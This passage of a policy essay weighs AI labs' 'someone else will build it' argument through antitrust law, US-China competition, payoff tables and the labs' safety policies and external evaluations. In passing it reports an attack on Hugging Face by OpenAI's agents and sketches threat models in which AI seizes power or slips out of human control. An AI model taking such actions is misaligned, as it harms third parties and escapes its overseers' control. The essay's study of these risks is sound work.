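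The law leaves more room for restraint than the labs' requests imply. Even the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find a violation when competitors merely adjust to one another without an agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do only that. A lab could publish its own policy on pace, let evaluators confirm that it follows the policy, and leave its rivals to decide how to respond. But the more clearly a lab says "we will slow down if you do", the more it sounds like an offer, and the lawsuit will test whether such public statements amount to an agreement.

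### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for a slowdown "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf points out that Anthropic was then preparing to go public and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

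Fudenberg and Koh's model is a partial reply. Firms that pace themselves do earn more than firms that race, as members of a cartel would, but the extra profit comes entirely from avoiding disaster. If there were no danger, both firms would earn more by racing. The leader also loses its lead, because it waits while the follower catches up.

However, the model assumes that development costs nothing. Development is so expensive that companies might well profit from slowing down together even if their AI systems were harmless. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

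Who benefits from a limit depends on its design. A cap that applies only to the most capable models holds back the leaders most and lets smaller companies catch up, whereas expensive requirements for every developer, or a ban on open weights, would protect the leaders. It also matters who sets the cap, and on this point Amodei's November proposals are better than his critics might expect. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would be odd requests from a company that only wanted protection.

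Even if the critics are right about motives, a slowdown could make AI safer. A rule can protect the public while enriching the companies it binds, and a legislature can tax the profits or open the market in other ways.

### What "if the others do" implies

When a lab says its competitors will build a model regardless, it treats their plans as independent of its own. Altman, Musk and Hassabis have now endorsed slowing down together with Anthropic. If they mean it, each lab races partly because the others do, and none of them can treat its rivals' speed as fixed.

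Labs that call for joint restraint may not mean it. In both versions of the payoff table, a lab is better off when its rival slows down, whatever it plans to do itself, so a lab that intends to race has just as much reason to call for joint restraint as one that intends to slow. Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has included a conditional promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building a general AI first. But as Felstead observes, the charter does not define when a project is close enough or safe enough to qualify.

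Actions that set a company back are better evidence than statements. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of Astra because of concerns about cybersecurity. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run and begun working with embedded evaluators. But both companies released stronger models in November, only two months after their chief executives had called for a slower pace. They had probably begun work on those models before September, so the next generation will be a fairer test of whether they will slow down.

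A lab can accept all this and keep building for now. In an assurance game, racing is the right response to a rival that races, and no common rule exists yet. But this defense is weaker than "they will build it regardless", because it holds only while the lab has good reason to think its rivals would not slow down with it. A lab that relies on this defense should meanwhile show its rivals what it is building and support a limit that would bind them all.

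The labs also need to say which companies they mean by "the others". A limit that applies only to American companies leaves out the Chinese developers a few months behind them.

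## Does the argument hold between the United States and China?

The argument gives the United States a good reason not to stop AI development unilaterally, but a much weaker reason to develop AI as fast as possible. China is close behind, and no authority can impose a common rule on both governments. But there is little evidence that China is racing toward the same goal, and its progress depends partly on American progress.

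### The case for staying ahead

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he wrote that he worries most about China because it is second in AI, it is the country most likely to overtake the United States, and its government already "operates a high-tech surveillance state".

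The argument is strongest if AI will give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. In that case, a country that loses the race might never get another chance, whereas a company that loses a commercial race can recover or find other work.

A lead might also improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment, and then negotiate from strength. Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop chip smuggling and distillation. Anthropic expects a lead that large to make it easier to work with Chinese experts on safety.

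This reasoning makes three assumptions:

1. China's government and companies are aiming at the same kind of AI.
2. They would reach it soon even if American progress slowed.
3. Coming first gives a lasting advantage.

The argument also assumes that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. That is true at ordinary levels of power, but if one country could dominate the rest, they would depend on its goodwill, and it is reasonable to trust an elected government more than one that already represses its own citizens.

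### What China is aiming at

Some Chinese companies, like American labs, openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

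The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 set adoption targets, including more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* describes a program that reaches into factories, vehicles, logistics and eldercare, and says China's advantage lies more in deploying technology at scale than in frontier research.

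In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that China deliberately stays one or two years behind America in AI models. It uses smuggled chips and American advances to keep the gap from growing to four or five years, and tries to win by being the first to put AI into robots, drones and missile targeting. He infers that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would worry more about America reaching it first.

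Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk and China, found no sign of a Chinese race to AGI in public statements, investment or the concentration of resources. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) relies on his findings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but it also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

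Public evidence can miss a secret program, as it did with Soviet biological weapons. But a secret race to AGI would need a lot of chips and money, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. In February 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon spent more than that on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The United States hasn't consistently treated AI as a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared only about winning a race would be unlikely to allow those sales.

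### Chips and capital

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and the tools to make them in October 2022. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the measures drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese labs have less computing power than American ones because of these controls, weaker domestic chips and much less access to capital, so they concentrate on efficiency. Liang has said that his company's problem is the chip bans, not money.

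American officials and labs mostly agree that chips are decisive. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, based his case mainly on access to advanced chips and criticized the Biden administration for not acting quickly or decisively enough to extend America's lead.

If that is right, it weakens the case for hurrying. The better the export controls work, the longer China would need to reach powerful AI on its own, and the more safely American labs could slow down. Amodei's position is consistent on this point, because he wants both to pace development and to keep the controls. Someone who says both that chip controls are crippling China and that America can't spare six months needs to explain how both can be true.

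### How American progress speeds up China

Lifland and colleagues argue that limits on American labs would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal. Distillation passes on only some of a model's abilities, but theft can give a trailing competitor the whole model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level protects against the best-funded state operations. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

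Chinese labs also learn from what Americans publish. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, judged that they knew nearly as much as American labs about how to build the best models, because companies such as Meta shared their methods and information leaked easily. America's remaining advantage was in model weights and hardware.

An invented example shows what a slowdown might do. Suppose American labs advance 12 points a year on some scale of capability, and Chinese labs stay six months, or 6 points, behind by copying them. Without copying, the Chinese labs could advance only 4 points a year.

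If the American labs now slow to 6 points a year, the Chinese labs keep catching up with existing models for six months, and the gap falls to 3 points. After that, they can copy only the slower American progress, so their speed also halves to 6 points a year and they stay six months behind.

If the Chinese labs could instead advance 8 points a year on their own, they would close the remaining 3-point gap in another year and a half and take the lead. Even then, they would be advancing by 8 points a year instead of 12. So a slowdown delays powerful AI in both cases, but it keeps the American lead only if the American labs stay at least as fast as the Chinese labs would be alone, and nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how fast that is.

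### Would China use the time to overtake?

Leavy (2026) takes the opposing view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* calls the American lead fragile, since the best Chinese models are only months behind and China does original work as well as stealing from others. In one example, China halves the gap within six months even if its own research is slow. Chinese chipmakers would also have more time to improve.

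The most serious objection to a long, unconditional American slowdown is that it could change China's aims too. If China's government accepts second place because leading is expensive, it might decide to try for first once that looked affordable.

The risk of China catching up is less serious if the slowdown is limited. American labs would keep their chips, which Parrack estimates at about nine times China's AI compute, so they could speed up again if a Chinese lab came close. The United States could also plan to lift the limit if its lead over China fell below a set size. That plan would fail if AI soon improved itself so quickly that a rival could pull away before anyone reacted.

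### How long a lead would last

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would give a country military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too.

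Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. AI at capability level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 even if AI at level 16 would not. A country would then need a long lead, and a rival could shorten it by stealing model weights, or by sabotaging or even bombing data centers.

Some worry that self-improving AI would magnify a short lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that fast, careless improvement also makes it more likely that no human stays in control, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has not won anything. This doesn't rule out a decisive lead, but it makes trying for one less valuable.

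Doubts that a lead would bring a lasting advantage apply to both countries. If a six-month lead would not let the United States dominate China, it would not let China dominate the United States either, and falling behind for a while would be harmful but bearable.

### The argument against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most of what a country does about frontier AI. They begin by granting what supporters of racing believe: AGI is feasible soon, it gives a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or likely to.

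They start with payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma and then revise two of them. The table gives one country's payoff.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give three reasons:

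- **There are several separate dangers.** AI could seize power, but people could also misuse it, a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or humans could gradually hand over control. Making AI do what its developers intend solves only the first problem.
- **Laws, treaties and institutions take time.** Better models can't speed these up much, and a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.
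- **Safety research depends on being able to stop.** A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if the developer can't hold the model back. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models.

The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is harder to get than supporters think.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But under the revised payoffs, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country that couldn't influence its rival should therefore race if there were any chance that the rival would.

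So the argument depends on a further premise, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if you do, which gives you 1. If you hold back, you get 3 when the rival holds back too and 0 when it doesn't. Holding back is then better if it creates more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will do the same. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so this threshold is just an illustration.)

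The best reply is that China will race whatever America does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and China would have a reason to start if America raced.

They also note that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff when both race might be below 0, and holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a dangerous race is worse than losing one. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent can reasonably answer differently from someone who puts it at 30 percent.

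A country can influence its rival in other ways. One proposal is mutual deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work for a while, but that better algorithms would eventually remove the need for large data centers, which are vulnerable to sabotage. They also think an attack on a data center could start a nuclear war. They prefer agreements that each side can verify, with severe penalties for violations, such as economic sanctions.

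Their definition of racing allows for the pacing that Amodei proposes. The argument is against putting speed ahead of everything else, not against staying near the frontier.

### Losing, war and loss of control

The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues has two of the same authors, so it isn't independent support. It describes three dangers of a race: America could lose, the race could start a war, or both countries could lose control of what they build.

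An AI race could raise the risk of war between the United States and China. Countries can't count each other's AI capability the way they can count missiles, so both might expect to win a war, or one might attack because it feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. A race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

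Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. They argue that the plan would work only if America reached superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war and the American government then wanted to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

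Some safety work makes sense even without an agreement, because no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American labs could share safety methods with China for the same reason, as long as those methods didn't also make Chinese models much more capable.

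### Whether talk of a race starts one

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could itself be dangerous, apart from the dangers of an actual race. In his later paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

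Werner explains how the story could come true. American companies tell it to win support in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If those leaders come to believe that falling behind means permanent subjection, they will try to catch up or to stop everyone else, perhaps by seizing Taiwan. Either response would seem to prove the Americans right.

The claim that the United States is in a race with China is useful in domestic politics. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by saying that "we're in a race with China". Such claims should be checked carefully for that reason, though a lobbyist with a selfish motive can still be right about China.

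Evidence that talk alone has changed Chinese policy is weaker. After the United States restricted chip sales, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion chip fund. China was responding to American actions more than to speeches. The fund was the third of its kind in about a decade, so China had started building up its chip industry before the controls, and American pressure has probably sped up that effort.

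### Talks between the two governments

Bessent's statement that China won't pause was a prediction, made shortly before the two governments began a new round of AI talks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that he was due to lead the American side. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

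During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

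The announced terms include no limit on the speed of development, so they don't show whether China would accept one. An incident channel is still useful, since a country that hears about a rival's accident directly is less likely to mistake it for an attack. A limit on speed would require much more than a channel, because each government would have to check what the other was training.

### What the national argument would justify for one company

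The national argument supports keeping some American labs at the frontier, but not any particular one. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, compared with one in China, so the United States could have lost one and kept its lead. The argument would justify a particular company only if no other could replace it, or if only that company could provide something the country needed, such as a defense against AI cyberattacks.

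Competition with China also doesn't explain why American labs race each other. If Anthropic releases a model a week before OpenAI, America's lead over China grows by a week at most. A limit that slowed all the American labs but kept them ahead of China would be fully consistent with the national argument. A lab that cites China when it opposes such a limit should show how much the limit would shrink America's lead.

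A lab that takes the national argument seriously also has to keep China from obtaining its work. A stronger model adds little to America's lead if Chinese companies can steal or distill it within months, and it brings powerful AI closer in both countries. The lab should therefore protect its weights well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, make distillation difficult, and be careful about publishing methods that increase capability. A company may have good reasons to publish a frontier model's weights, but it can't justify doing so as a way to stay ahead of China.

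## Is it better to have a careful lab at the frontier?

Anthropic has probably made its rivals somewhat more careful, but nobody has shown that this outweighs its part in speeding up the field. Rivals have copied its policies and promises more readily than its restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its most demanding promise, to stop training models that it couldn't make safe enough.

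The careful-builder claim is that the outcome is better with a particular lab at the frontier than with only its rivals there. To establish this, we need to know both that the lab is well run and how its rivals would have behaved without it, which is as hard to observe as when they would have built its models.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei describes three ways a careful lab can improve the whole industry. It can publish safety methods for others to adopt. Its good practices can attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff. And its detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee the technology.

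Amodei is most specific about recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have told them, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice whether or not they care about it, which would mislead rival companies. Recruitment may also have a less visible drawback, since a safety-minded researcher who joins Anthropic can no longer argue for caution at OpenAI or Google.

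The race to the top works best for a lab in the lead, but Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a lab that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second place.

In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two thirds. This gives a rough idea of how much good a careful lab must do to make up for the acceleration it causes. If the lab brings dangerous capabilities forward by one month, researchers lose a month of work, and the lab has to reduce the danger by about 8 percent in other ways to break even. The figure is about 15 percent for two months, which is roughly the acceleration from one lab's racing in Gan's model, and about 40 percent for six months. The lab also has to make up for any danger from its own models.

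### The spread of safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company hoped that its rivals would write similar policies.

Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) judged that this had worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI's came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024.

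But others were also pushing AI companies to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading companies to publish theirs before the summit it hosted in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. METR, under an earlier name, had helped develop the idea and promoted it to the whole industry. Most large labs would probably have had some written policy by the end of 2024 anyway. By going first, Anthropic may have brought these policies about a few months sooner and influenced what they contained.

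A lab that makes the inevitability argument claims that its rivals would have built the same models without it, but would not have adopted the same safety practices. Both claims can be true, because customers pay for capability more reliably than for caution. But if a rival releases a similar model and adopts a similar safety policy soon after the lab does, the lab can't cite the short delay as proof that the rival would have built the model anyway and also as proof that the lab influenced the policy.

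Laws now require some of what the policies introduced. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Even a company with no interest in Anthropic's example would have to write something similar. Anthropic says that the voluntary policies helped inform these laws. That is plausible, since legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, and this influence on the law could be the policy's most lasting effect.

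Some of Anthropic's rivals have also adopted one of its technical safeguards. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It turned on the stricter safeguards that include them in May 2025, and it says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. OpenAI would probably have needed some such defense anyway, because in April 2025 it had published a framework that required adequate safeguards before it released any model with a high capability to cause severe harm.

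### Evaluators inside the labs

The clearest case of a rival responding to Anthropic came on September 12, 2026, when Altman promised to match its commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI has delivered less than he promised. By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team such access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months "with scoped rules of access". Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work.

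NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers think this falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. He also points out that OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

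Outside evaluators would probably have gained deeper access even without Anthropic's commitment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring. Researchers had also long argued that testing should begin earlier than just before a model's release, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave them a vivid example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

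Anthropic probably contributed most by setting a standard. Because it offered evaluators employee-like access and Altman promised to match it, researchers and journalists can now judge OpenAI by that standard. But the standard is still vague. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what these evaluators should be allowed to see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

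### What METR found at Anthropic

Amodei's third mechanism, better public information, has produced some findings inconvenient for Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

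METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

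The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

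Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic already had. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

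An acceleration of this size leaves a careful lab less time to study each generation of models. It also means the lab best known for caution is moving much faster than a year ago. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outside group study this and publish a conclusion that strengthens the case for regulating it, since a less careful company might have kept the figures to itself.

But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if true, but outsiders can't check it. The explanation also points to a conflict within Amodei's strategy, because a careful lab helps the public by publishing what it knows, but some of that knowledge would help its rivals go faster.

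### The promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined the safeguards that each level of capability required and promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For a race to the top to work, rivals most needed to copy this kind of restraint, because it would have cost money.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, from which these are the most relevant:

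| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between capability tests from three months to six |
| May 2025 | Narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, dropped the promise to pause, and began publishing safety goals and regular risk reports |
| Early April 2026 | Made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate |
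| Late April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request outside reviews of risk reports |

Some of these changes improved the policy. Anthropic had completed one set of tests three days late and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, low-quality work. The May 2025 change is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied it.

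Anthropic gives three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that they were dangerous. Second, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

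Competition isn't on that list, but Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as telling *Time* magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The third reason also depends partly on competition. If no company could meet a requirement, every company bound by it would have to stop, and stopping would hurt each of them much less if they all stopped together.

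Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might loosen its requirements if another developer went ahead without comparable ones. So it didn't break a promise it had called unchangeable, but many people had understood the policy as a commitment to pause whatever its rivals did. Someone who supported Anthropic for that reason has grounds to feel misled.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That is more honest than keeping a requirement it expected to miss, and the risk reports have given METR something specific to criticize. In November, Anthropic also delayed its next training run, which showed that it can still hold back when no rule forces it to. But rivals get much less assurance from Anthropic's freedom to pause than they would from a promise, because they can't tell in advance when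 it will pause.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote the inevitability argument into its safety rules. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions. Before making a change, it would confirm that the risks had shifted, announce the change publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

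The reasoning behind the clause makes sense in some cases. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out a certain attack, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. But a second model can add danger if it is easier to use, more capable or available to more people. The third condition therefore matters most, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether it has been met.

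Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. They had reason to worry about several labs adopting it. Suppose two labs have safeguards rated 8 on an invented 10-point scale, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. Under the clause, both careful labs could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The least careful lab would in effect set the standard for everyone, which is the opposite of a race to the top.

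The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. A frightening incident at a lab can therefore make the lab more careful without a rival's example.

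### What a rival leaves out

Even if somebody is bound to build a model, its developer still decides what to teach it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

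This choice mattered more than it would have for a private model because Moonshot published the weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a separate filter, but restoring knowledge that the model never learned takes more training. But the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. Somebody who wanted a cheap tool for hacking would still be much better off with the new model.

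The example supports Amodei's view that how a company builds AI matters as well as whether it builds it. It also weakens any lab's claim to be uniquely careful, because Moonshot accepted a lower score for the sake of safety while trying to catch up with richer companies. Labs often describe the competitor who would replace them as reckless, but a lab has to compare itself with what its rivals actually do to show that the world is better off with it at the frontier.

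### A defense from someone who thinks AI may kill everyone

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith gives one of the most careful defenses of working at a frontier lab. Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of AI. He took a job helping to design Claude's character, although he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future.

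Carlsmith doesn't think the medical or economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify that risk. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build it yet.

Carlsmith still thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the most capable models, share convincing evidence of danger, show that good practices are workable and support regulation with some authority. He expects Anthropic to do these things more than its rivals would, and he thinks their value outweighs the harm of its contribution to the race. The AI industry without Anthropic seems worse to him.

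He points out a weakness in that thought experiment himself. Without Anthropic, its employees would be doing something else, and some of them might be making other labs or governments more careful. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the right comparison is partly with an OpenAI that had kept them. Nobody knows how cautious that OpenAI would have been, but ignoring that possibility may overstate Anthropic's value.

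Someone might answer that Anthropic should stop because it wants every lab to stop. Carlsmith replies that this reasoning works only if the other labs' decisions are likely to resemble Anthropic's. He thinks some of them intend to "charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does", so Anthropic's choice would not be a guide to theirs.

One reader said the essay reads like a "full justification for not working at Anthropic", and that Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty instead. Carlsmith was also judging a company that was about to pay him, and he acknowledges that salary and equity could distort his views. But he argues that people inside a lab can promote restraint too, and that somebody has to learn how to make AI safe for a pause to be useful.

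Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when it would badly damage the company's business. This is the main weakness of his defense, since a careful lab is most valuable when caution would hurt its business most. Anthropic's record so far is mixed. It kept Claude private in 2022 at considerable cost, but it dropped its promise to pause, which had not yet forced it to stop.

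### If no builder is careful enough

Olle Häggström thinks being more careful than one's rivals is beside the point. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He wrote that Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50, but he raised that estimate to 85 after reading the November essay.

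Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), in which OpenAI or Anthropic would shut down its frontier work without waiting for other labs to do the same, and tell the public why.

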